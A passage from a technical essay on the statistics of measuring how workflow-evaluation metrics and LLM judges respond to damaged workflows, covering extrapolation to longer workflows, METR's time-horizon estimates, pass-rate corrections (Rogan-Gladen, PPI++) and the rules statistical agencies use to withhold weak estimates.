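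Fitting the line to the three published averages with equal weights has the same effect. The long stratum then has a leverage of 0.91, and the fitted slope falls by 0.25 with each doubling of length instead of rising. This line gives 0.13 at 48 steps, whereas the first gave 0.93. A quadratic curve through all three averages gives −0.68, which would mean that the judge awards much higher scores when more steps are missing. The corpus has no 48-step workflows, so it can't rule out any of these estimates.

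### Predicting the longest workflows from the rest

A team can test extrapolation on its own data by holding out the longest stratum, fitting a curve to the shorter ones and predicting sensitivity in the held-out stratum. The team should choose the stratum's boundary and the type of curve beforehand, and decide how large an error would matter. It should also record a baseline prediction that sensitivity stays the same beyond the longest stratum in the fit, because the curve is useful only if it predicts more accurately than this baseline.

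With only two shorter strata, the line passes through both averages, and the prediction for the third is

predicted slope = middle + 1.71 × (middle − short).

The factor 1.71 is the number of doublings from 10 steps to 24 (1.26) divided by the number from 6 to 10 (0.74). Extrapolating to 24 steps therefore multiplies any error in the difference between the two shorter strata by 1.71. The next table applies the test to part of the WorkflowPerturb results. Its last column divides the gap between prediction and measurement by the gap's standard error, which accounts for noise in both and is calculated from the same borrowed spreads.

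| Metric and perturbation | 5–7 steps | 8–15 steps | Predicted, 16 or more | Measured, 16 or more | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, missing steps | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 4.9 |
| BLEU, compressed steps | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 0.74 | 3.1 |
| GLEU, compressed steps | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 0.70 | 3.6 |
| Kendall's tau, compressed steps | 1.45 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
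| Graph F1, missing steps | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.8 |

For the judge, BLEU and GLEU, the slope rises from the short stratum to the middle one and then falls, so a line fitted to the shorter workflows wrongly predicts a further rise. BLEU and GLEU are so similar that their failures are closer to one finding than two. The slope for Kendall's tau continues to fall, as predicted, but it drops by 0.37 from the middle stratum instead of the predicted 0.22.

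Tau passes the test because noise could easily explain the remaining gap. The pass is weak evidence, though, since a test on 22 workflows can detect a bad prediction much more easily than it can confirm a good one. The 95% interval for the prediction error runs from about −0.12 to 0.41, so the line could be nearly right or could overstate tau's slope by 0.4.

Across the 21 combinations of metric and perturbation, the change from the short stratum to the middle one continues in the same direction in 10 cases and reverses in 11. The line's predictions miss by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.16 for assuming no change from the middle stratum. This difference isn't strong evidence, because the 21 comparisons are noisy and not independent. The line still misses by 0.18 if the assumed lengths are 11 and 20 steps instead of 10 and 24. On this corpus, fitting a trend in length was no better than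 ignoring length, and neither approach was accurate for the judge.

Anyone with scores for individual workflows could run a more informative version of this test. They could fit the line to workflows of up to 7 steps and predict those with 8 to 10, then fit it to workflows of up to 10 steps and predict those with 11 to 15. Both predicted ranges probably contain enough workflows to reveal fairly small errors. Poor predictions would be a strong reason not to extend the line to 24 steps, while good ones would show only that it holds slightly beyond the lengths it was fitted to.

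### The same problem in METR's time horizons

The best-documented case of this statistical problem comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR also fits a curve to length, has few examples at the long end, and gets the most attention for its estimates there. Its results are not evidence about the workflow judge, because METR measures what models can do rather than how metrics respond to damage.

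*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Models usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

To estimate the horizon, METR has a model attempt each task several times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

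probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. A team could use the same formula for an alarm, with the number of steps in place of *t* and the detection rate in place of the probability of success.

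The version of the suite that METR used in early 2026 had about 230 tasks from some 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest took one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. If the tasks were spread evenly, there would be about 14 for each doubling of length. When it announced this version, METR (2026) reported 31 tasks of eight hours or more, not many more than the 22 long workflows. Only five of the 31 had human times that were measured rather than estimated.

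METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. Each round resamples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve. This accounts for the tendency of related tasks to succeed or fail together. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

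The upper limit is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, as Lee explains, and this kind of measurement needs tasks that the model fails. By a rough calculation, the published figures imply a *β* of about 0.6. On that curve, the model would still complete 37% of 30-hour tasks, and its success rate would fall to 10% only at about 480 hours, 16 times the length of the longest task METR could have given it.

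### How much the choice of curve matters

A bootstrap interval also leaves out the error from choosing the wrong curve, because every round fits the same formula. In March 2026, after correcting a fitting error that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%, METR tested its other choices by refitting the Opus 4.6 results with about a dozen alternatives. These included curves with thicker tails, a logistic curve with the same *β* for every model, and flexible methods that assume almost nothing about the curve's shape. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, but their estimates generally stayed inside the very wide interval.

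Results on short tasks can distort the estimate for long ones. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

This happens because models occasionally fail trivial tasks. If the logistic curve gives such a task a 99.9% chance of success, failing it adds ten times as much to the fitting loss as failing a task with even odds. The fit becomes shallower to reduce that loss. With no tasks longer than 30 hours to keep the curve low at the long end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the easy failures steepens the curve and shortens the horizon. If an alarm occasionally misses obvious damage in six-step workflows, those misses could distort its fitted detection rate at 40 steps in the same way.

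A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, and METR recomputed the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR treats the result as an illustration of how much a few tasks can matter.

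METR then cross-validated the curves by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results for the missing family. The logistic curve with a shared *β* predicted best, but several others, including the original logistic, did about equally well. The shared-*β* curve implies a horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, judging from METR's other published figures, while the original implies 12 hours. Curves with similar predictive accuracy can therefore give horizons that differ by several hours at the edge of the data.

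Leaving out a family of tasks tests whether a curve can predict unfamiliar kinds of task, but it doesn't test extrapolation to greater length, because the other families cover much the same lengths. A test of extrapolation would leave out all tasks longer than, say, eight hours. A workflow team needs both checks, since its long workflows may differ from the others in source as well as in length.

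The curve may also bend where data are plentiful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces. Difficulty hardly rose with length among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but was close to linear in log time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who had seen only tasks of 2 to 30 minutes might have concluded that length barely affects difficulty.

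### The 16-hour notice and METR's critics

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. This limit was well below the length of the longest task, 30 hours, because locating a point on a curve requires data on both sides of it.

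Lee argues that the suite has so few unsolved tasks at the top of its range that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Adding more long tasks of the same kind would address that complaint, but not Witkin's more fundamental objection in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the results rest on a very small, biased sample of METR's peers.

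One of the paper's main authors conceded much of this in a METR commentary on its limitations. The author wrote that the original suite of about 170 tasks was small because the team had put quality first, and that the lack of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem. The author would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. The author also had no idea whether the true horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Enlarging the suite helped somewhat, reducing the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

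The same author still defends the trend, meaning how fast horizons have grown across model generations. The trend spans several orders of magnitude, so a factor-of-two error in one model's horizon hardly affects it. An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports that distinction. When it allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less robust, with intervals 14% wider and estimates 28% to 47% higher once failed human attempts counted too. Teams that extrapolate a metric's sensitivity usually need a level at the edge of the data, which is the less robust kind of figure.

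In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Adding longer tasks is the right way to constrain the far end of the curve, but very long tasks bring back the problem of estimated times. In its March analysis, METR found that only about 80% of estimated times were within a factor of four of the true length. It also suspected that it had overestimated most of its longest tasks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Workflow teams can avoid this problem by counting steps instead of estimating times.

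### When extrapolation is defensible

The best support for extrapolation is a known mechanism, which Graph F1 has for missing steps. If it matches steps perfectly, its score depends on the share of steps missing and not on length, so the slope of 0.70 calculated earlier for a 20-step workflow should also hold at 60 steps. The fitted line predicted 0.65 for the long stratum, below the measured 0.69, because it extended the small drop from 0.73 to 0.70, some of which may come from severity rounding. It remains uncertain whether Graph F1 can still match steps correctly among 60 descriptions, many of them similar, but a team can check this by scoring undamaged but reworded workflows of that length.

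The judge has no such mechanism. If its rubric does lead it to count missing steps, its slope should shrink once even mild damage removes most of the points from its score. That would produce a bend at some length, which a line fitted to short workflows would miss.

The choice of curve matters less when the extrapolation is short. Three curves can be fitted to the judge's two shorter strata: one that stays flat after the middle stratum, one that is linear in log length, and one that is linear in length. At 12 steps they predict slopes of 0.85, 0.87 and 0.89, so the choice would rarely affect a decision. At 24 steps they predict 0.85, 0.97 and 1.10, and at 48 steps 0.85, 1.06 and about 1.5. Such disagreement shows that the prediction depends on the assumed curve. Even where the three agree, they may be wrong, because all of them would miss a sudden bend at greater lengths.

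The third support is a hold-out test that spans at least as many doublings of length as the extrapolation and is precise enough to detect an error that would matter. Predicting 15-step workflows from seven-step ones spans about one doubling. That test would lend some support to extrapolating from 20 steps to 40, if the longer workflows come from similar sources, but not from 20 to 100, which is more than two doublings.

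With a sound mechanism and a passed test, a team could reasonably rely on a modest extrapolation, reporting it as one alongside the fitted range and the predictions of rival shapes. Otherwise, the extrapolated figure is only a hypothesis, though it can still help the team decide which workflows to collect. For instance, extending the line from the shorter strata gives Kendall's tau a slope of about 0.92 for compressed steps at 48 steps. A small batch of workflows of that length would show whether the slope levels off there or keeps falling toward zero.

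## How does uncertain sensitivity affect reported pass rates?

Teams often report the share of outputs that a judge passes. If the judge makes mistakes, that share differs from the share of outputs that are correct, and correcting it requires the judge's detection rate. When the detection rate for long workflows is estimated from about twenty examples, the corrected pass rate for those workflows is at least as uncertain as the detection rate.

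### Correcting a pass rate

Two accuracies describe a judge that passes or fails each output. Let *c* be the chance that it passes a correct output, and *d* the chance that it catches a faulty one, which is the detection rate. The outputs that pass are a mixture of correct ones and faulty ones that the judge missed. If *θ* is the true share of correct outputs, the expected pass rate is

*p* = *θ* × *c* + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − *d*).

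Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *d* − 1) / (*c* + *d* − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. The paper treats a correct output as the thing to detect, so its "sensitivity" is *c* and its "specificity" is the detection rate.

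Suppose a judge passes 700 of 1,000 short workflows and 700 of 1,000 long ones. It passes 90% of correct workflows at either length, but it catches 90% of faulty short workflows and only 60% of faulty long ones. The table shows what these invented rates imply.

| | Short workflows | Long workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| Correct workflows | 750 | 600 |
| Correct workflows that pass | 675 | 540 |
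| Faulty workflows that pass | 25 | 160 |
| Total that pass | 700 | 700 |

The judge reports a pass rate of 0.70 for both short and long workflows, but the true rate is 0.75 for short ones and 0.60 for long ones. With the judge's error rates on long workflows, the reported pass rate is too high whenever fewer than 80% of the outputs are correct.

A team with 22 faulty long workflows would not know that the judge's detection rate is 60%. If the judge caught 13 of them, the Wilson interval calculated earlier runs from 0.39 to 0.77. Using the unrounded ends of that interval in the correction gives estimates of the true pass rate from 0.30 to 0.70. This range assumes that the other two inputs are exact.

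Uncertainty about the detection rate matters less when nearly all outputs are correct, because the judge has few faulty outputs to miss. If the raw pass rate were 0.88 instead of 0.70, the same interval for the detection rate would give a corrected rate between 0.93 and 0.97. The corrected rate would then depend mostly on *c*. Lowering the detection rate from 0.90 to 0.60 would reduce the corrected rate by less than two points, whereas raising *c* from 0.90 to 0.95 would reduce it by about nine.

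The correction also assumes that faults in real outputs are as easy to catch as those used to measure the detection rate. The missing-steps alarm's detection rate was 58.4% for 30% deletions and 99.7% for 50% deletions. With a raw pass rate of 0.70 and *c* at 0.90, these rates would give corrected pass rates of 0.59 and 0.78. A team that calibrates on severe damage will therefore overestimate its pass rate if its real faults are milder.

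### When the denominator is close to zero

The denominator, *c* + *d* − 1, is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, the difference Mohammadi recommends. Statisticians call it Youden's index, and it is 1 for a perfect judge. The raw pass rate is 0.70 and *c* is 0.90 throughout the table.

| Detection rate | Denominator | Corrected pass rate | Increase if the detection rate is 5 points higher |
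|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 to 2 points |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 4 points |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 10 points |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 20 points |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.00 | still negative |

At a detection rate of 0.30, the judge passes 70% of faulty outputs, so the raw pass rate would be 70% if every output were faulty. At 0.20, the formula gives an impossible answer because a judge that passes 90% of correct outputs and 80% of faulty ones should pass between 80% and 90% overall, not 70%. Either one of the three inputs is off by chance or the calibration doesn't apply to these outputs. Lee and colleagues cut such values off at 0 or 1, which is sensible for an interval but can hide the problem. At 0.10, the formula's denominator is zero because the judge passes 90% of outputs whatever their quality.

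### An interval that includes every input

The full uncertainty comes from the batch of judged outputs and from both calibration groups. With *n* judged outputs, *m*₀ faulty calibration examples and *m*₁ correct ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁] / (*c* + *d* − 1)².

Lee and colleagues build a 95% interval from this formula after adding one success and one failure to each calibration group, so that a perfect record doesn't imply zero uncertainty. They tested it in simulations with a detection rate of 0.7, a *c* of 0.9, 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration examples. Across 21 true pass rates, with 10,000 repetitions each, the interval's coverage stayed close to 95%. Intervals computed from the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's two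 kinds of error cancelled out.

In Chatbot Arena, people vote on which of two model responses is better. The method's interval for a model's win rate there contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model, but was 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Suppose a judge passes 700 of 1,000 long workflows. In calibration, it catches 13 of 22 faulty workflows and passes 20 of 22 correct ones. The method of Lee and colleagues then gives an interval from 0.36 to 0.86 for the true pass rate. The 1,000 judged workflows account for only 6% of the variance in the estimate, so judging more of them would hardly narrow the interval. The rest of the variance comes from the calibration examples, with the correct ones contributing slightly more than the faulty ones.

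Even this interval's lower end is probably too high, because the interval is symmetric but the corrected rate falls increasingly fast as the detection rate drops. A low detection rate alone could bring the corrected rate down to 0.30. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles this by simulation. It draws the raw rate and both accuracies from their posterior distributions 200,000 times and corrects each draw. With 48 calibration examples for each of the two conditions it compared, the interval for the difference between them still included zero.

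### Dividing the calibration examples

A team that can choose its calibration examples should put more of them where they reduce the variance most. When both accuracies are high, Lee and colleagues show that the best ratio of faulty to correct examples is about

*m*₀ / *m*₁ = (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *d*)/(1 − *c*)].

Neither accuracy is known beforehand, so one suggestion is to start with about ten examples of each kind and use the results to decide how to divide the rest. In simulations, this gave shorter intervals than splitting the same 200 examples equally.

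With a raw pass rate of 0.70 and a *c* of 0.90, a detection rate of 0.90 requires about 30 faulty examples in every 100. For a detection rate of 0.60, the approximation gives about 46, but it is inaccurate at a rate that low, and minimising the variance formula directly gives 52. A team that assumed the short-workflow detection rate would therefore collect too few faulty long workflows to find out that long workflows have a lower rate.

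How the labels are divided among workflow lengths can matter more. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates separate error rates for each stratum because a single pair of rates would mix easy cases with hard ones. It distributes the human labels either in proportion to each stratum's size or with extra labels for the more uncertain strata. In the corpus of Kanda and colleagues, proportional allocation would give workflows of 16 or more steps about four labels in every 1,000, far too few to estimate either error rate.

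### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses labelled examples only to learn how the judge errs. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead has people label a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, then subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its overall pass rate:

corrected rate = judge's pass rate − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict),

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the pass rate among the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, with a weight that depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to zero and only the human labels count. Nothing is divided by a number close to zero.

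*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods on simulated sets of 2,000 outputs with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. When the judge was right 60% of the time on both correct and faulty outputs, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The paper also proves that, in large samples, even basic PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

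The difference was also large on real votes from Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues took three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and used a random 10% of the votes as labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, nominal 90% intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. Both methods' intervals contained the true win rate about 90% of the time or more. The judges were poor, with a Youden's index between 0.14 and 0.46.

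The same comparison can be made for the 1,000 long workflows, assuming that the true pass rate is 0.60 and the judge has the accuracies in the first table. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be as informative as PPI++:

effective labels = labels / [1 − *ρ*² × (1 − labels/outputs)],

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Here *ρ*² is 0.29, so 44 labels are worth about 60. The 95% interval would be about 25 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 29 with the 44 human labels alone, compared with 50 for the Rogan-Gladen correction from 44 calibration examples. Arawjo advises aiming for a *ρ*² of at least 0.4, with 30 or more labels, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

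When people can label some outputs, it may be better not to use the judge at all. According to Lee and colleagues, a Rogan-Gladen estimate can be more precise than the same number of human labels, but only with a good judge. If *c* and *d* are equal, their condition requires both to be above about 85%, even when the true pass rate is one half, which is the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

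But PPI needs labels on a random sample of real outputs, and deliberately damaged workflows don't provide that. Two thirds of the variants made by Kanda and colleagues contain faults by design. If a team used such a mixture as its labelled sample, PPI would estimate a pass rate of 0.47 for the long workflows in the example instead of 0.60. Rogan-Gladen would still give 0.60, because it uses the judge's accuracy on correct and faulty outputs separately, so their proportions in the labelled sample don't matter.

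*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) measured this advantage. When the calibration and test data had different shares of correct outputs, Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007. The paper's own method, which calibrates continuous judge scores, was off by 0.14 when 30% or 70% of the calibration outputs were correct. A team with damaged variants but no human labels on real long outputs will therefore have to use Rogan-Gladen and accept its wide intervals.

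Human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's estimated accuracies then measure its agreement with the annotators, and that correcting for this requires the annotators' error rates. Deliberately removing steps from a workflow largely avoids the problem, since the team knows which steps are missing.

### Sharing one calibration

Rogan-Gladen doesn't depend on the share of correct outputs, so it might be possible to calibrate a judge once and reuse the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this across models by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler measured the judges' accuracies on a third of the questions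 and used the rest for the comparison.

In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as judge.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
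| PPI++, separate calibrations | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Using Qwen's calibration for both models made the error in the uncorrected comparison much worse, and the interval for the difference between the models still lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so correcting Gemma's results with Qwen's calibration gave an estimated accuracy of 24%, when the true figure was 77%. Calibrating each model separately removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size.

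A check for differences between the calibrations would have revealed the problem in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in Youden's index included zero (−0.12, interval −0.25 to 0.02). With the shared calibration, Gemma still appeared 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0). Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration.

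Using a calibration from short workflows on long ones carries the same risk. This is an inference, since none of these studies moved a calibration from one length to another. Lee and colleagues mention response length as something that could break their assumption of constant error rates, and suggest separate calibrations for short and long responses, but they didn't test this. Fiedler's formula for the error from a borrowed calibration applies to lengths without any change in the algebra:

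error = [*θ* × (*c*_long − *c*_short) − (1 − *θ*) × (*d*_long − *d*_short)] / (*c*_short + *d*_short − 1).

Here *θ* is the true pass rate for long workflows. In the example, *c* is the same at both lengths and the detection rate falls by 0.30, so the error is 0.4 × 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.15. The shared calibration gives 0.75 at both lengths and hides a real difference of 15 points. It would overstate the overall pass rate by 7.5 points in a workload split evenly between short and long workflows, but by less than 0.1 points in Kanda and colleagues' corpus.

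Errors in the two accuracies can also cancel. If the judge passed only 70% of correct long workflows, the shared calibration would give exactly 60%, the true pass rate. But the errors would cancel only at that pass rate. If the system improved until 90% of its long workflows were correct, the shared calibration would report 71%.

In the closest test of a transferred calibration, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) fitted corrections to judges' scores in one subject area and applied them in another. In one set of 448 transfers, a standard method improved the scores on average but made them worse in about a quarter of cases (interval 10% to 41%). These results are rather imprecise because each subject area had only 40 questions, but they suggest that a transfer that helps on average can still fail for a particular group.

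*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether reviewers had made similar points, then corrected the results for the model's error rates. In calibration, the model detected 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. None of the calibration pairs compared two human reviewers, so the paper calls applying these rates to such pairs "a plausible but untested assumption". The 95% intervals include the sampling error in both rates, but they can't account for the possibility that the model behaves differently on human pairs. For long workflows, 22 faulty examples at least allow a direct estimate of sensitivity.

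## What rules flag or withhold a weak estimate?

A team with an estimate from 22 workflows can publish it, publish it with a warning or leave it out. Statistical agencies make this choice for thousands of figures at a time, so they use fixed rules. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) explains that the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) needs an automatic rule because many of its reports have no room for standard errors or intervals. Most rules set a limit on the number of examples, the width of the confidence interval, the error relative to the estimate, or the effective sample size, and the same estimate can pass one limit and fail another.

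### Minimum counts

A minimum count is the easiest rule to apply. HEDIS is a standard set of measures for US health plans, such as the share of eligible members who received a screening. NCQA's *2026 Health Plan Ratings Methodology* (2025) marks many HEDIS results "NA" when fewer than 30 members were eligible. The minimum is 100 responses for patient surveys and 150 events for risk-adjusted measures of how much care members use. The document gives no derivation for these numbers.

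A count rule depends only on the number of examples, so it can allow a less precise estimate and withhold a more precise one. If 15 of a plan's 30 eligible members received the recommended care, NCQA would report a rate of 50%, although the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 31% to 69%. NCQA would report no rate for a plan with 29 eligible members who all received the recommended care, although the interval is narrower, from 88% to 100%.

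The US school assessment NAEP (National Assessment of Educational Progress) has a minimum with a published derivation. According to NCES's *Minimum School and Student Sample Sizes for Reporting Group Results*, NAEP reports a group only if the sample includes at least 62 of its students. That is roughly the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the group and the whole population. With the usual 5% significance level, the calculation is

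2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² = 62.7.

The 2 at the front is the design effect, the factor by which related examples raise the variance of an estimate. Students from the same school tend to be similar, so NAEP assumes that its samples have twice the variance of independent ones. If the examples were independent, about 31 would be enough.

The number 62 is therefore appropriate only if half a standard deviation is the difference that matters. With the standard deviations borrowed earlier, that is a slope difference of about 0.29 for the judge and 0.10 for Graph F1, so 62 would be enough to detect a small change in Graph F1 but only a fairly large one in the judge. AIR's *An Appraisal of Small Area Estimation Methods* notes that the rule also frequently suppresses results for demographic minorities.

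Some minimum sample sizes have little to do with precision. US states set minimum group sizes of 5 to 30 students, and Center for Assessment's *Guidance for Addressing N-Size in School Accountability and Reporting Systems* attributes the choice to three conflicting aims: privacy, reliability and including as many groups as possible. A minimum chosen to prevent readers from identifying a student doesn't show how many workflows a metric needs.

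In AI evaluation, Arawjo's software package evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 examples, and applies the same minimum to human labels used to correct a judge. Arawjo describes the cutoff as "loosely informed" by simulations, in which 15 was the sample size where it was hardest to limit false findings and still detect real ones. The cutoff concerns only whether the statistical methods work at all, and an interval from 15 examples can be valid but still far too wide to support a decision.

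### Interval width and relative error

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) requires at least 30 examples for a proportion, then computes its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. It withholds the proportion if the interval is 30 percentage points wide or more, and normally publishes it if the interval is 5 points wide or less. For widths in between, it withholds the proportion if the width is more than 130% of the estimate. A reviewer checks any proportion of exactly 0% or 100%.

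With 30 examples, NCHS's rules allow few rates to be reported. If an alarm caught 25 of 30 damaged workflows, the interval would be 29 percentage points wide and the rules would allow the rate, but at 24 of 30 it would be 31 points wide and they would not. A rate of one half would need nearly 50 examples to be allowed.

Statistics Canada mostly uses relative error. It divides the standard error by the estimate to get the coefficient of variation (CV). Statistics Canada's *Guide to the Labour Force Survey 2025* (2025) gives the categories that its household surveys generally follow:

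- **Up to 16.5%:** release without restriction.
- **Above 16.5% and up to 33.3%:** release with a warning.
- **Above 33.3%:** not recommended for release.

The guide does not explain these limits, but a CV of 33.3% means that the estimate is three standard errors above zero. Its 95% interval extends about 65% of the estimate to either side, so its total width is 130%, the same as NCHS's relative limit. Statistics Canada has also published other limits. Its archived table *Quality indicators* puts the boundary for "too unreliable to be published" at 35%, and another of its guidelines also rejects any estimate from fewer than 30 examples.

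The same CV can correspond to intervals of very different widths. When planning a survey of language minorities, Statistics Canada treated a CV of 25% on a proportion of 8% as equivalent to an interval 8 percentage points wide. On a proportion of 50%, the same CV would mean an interval 49 points wide.

Under a relative-error rule, a rate can also pass while its complement fails. Suppose an alarm catches 21 of 22 damaged workflows. The detection rate of 95% has a CV of 5% and passes, but the miss rate of 5% has a CV of 98% and fails, even though both rates have the same standard error. Parker and colleagues call relative error too strict for very small proportions and too lenient for very large ones, which is why NCHS also uses absolute width. When a proportion passes and its complement fails, NCHS prints the passing one and adds a footnote about the other. Before adopting these steps, CDC,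 the parent agency of NCHS, judged survey estimates by relative error.

The problem is worse for a sensitivity slope because a team following the rule would publish the result if the judge worked well and withhold it if the judge hardly responded to missing steps. The judge's standard error on long workflows is about 0.124, so Statistics Canada's limits would allow any slope above 0.75 without a warning and advise against releasing any slope below 0.37. For harmless rewording, where the ideal slope is 0, the CV grows without limit as the slope approaches 0.

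Statistics Canada has a similar problem with its unemployment estimates, since the CV rises when unemployment falls, even if the survey is just as good. For its quality targets, it uses an adjusted CV, which replaces the current unemployment proportion with a fixed reference of 4.5%. The equivalent for slopes would be to divide every standard error by the same reference slope. Limiting that ratio would amount to limiting the interval's absolute width.

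### Effective sample size

A weak estimate can pass any minimum if variants are counted instead of workflows. The 22 long workflows have 198 variants, enough to pass all the limits above, and the 66 variants with missing steps would pass NAEP's minimum of 62. But variants of one workflow share most of their wording and structure, so an alarm may well catch all three severities of an error or miss all three.

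NCHS therefore also requires an effective sample size of 30, where

effective sample size = number of examples / design effect.

For equal groups of *m* related examples, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. If *ρ* is 0.8 for the three severities, the design effect is 2.6, and the 66 variants give about as much information as 25 independent ones. An effective sample size of 25 would fail NCHS's rule, even though 66 is more than twice the minimum.

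This rule's weakness is that it relies on an estimate of the design effect, often made from very few groups. In its complex surveys, NCHS sends any estimate with fewer than eight degrees of freedom to a reviewer. The degrees of freedom are usually the number of sampling units (such as counties) minus the number of strata. With eight degrees of freedom, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of 50%. NAEP publishes only statistics whose standard errors are based on at least five sampling units. It also used to mark estimates with a large CV to warn that their standard errors were unreliable, but stopped after research on its 2003 samples showed that a large CV was a poor indicator of this.

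The closest equivalent to a sampling unit in the workflow corpus is a source dataset. There are seven, so the long workflows would have only six degrees of freedom by this count, even if they came from all seven sources. The analogy is loose because nobody drew the sources at random, but it shows why the number of sources matters as well as the number of workflows.

### A minimum built into the method

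Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, and the minimum number of examples it needs is calculated rather than set by convention. The figures below are calculations, not published results.

Suppose a team wants an alarm that catches at least 95% of damaged long workflows. It scores *n* of them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

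*k* = 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up,

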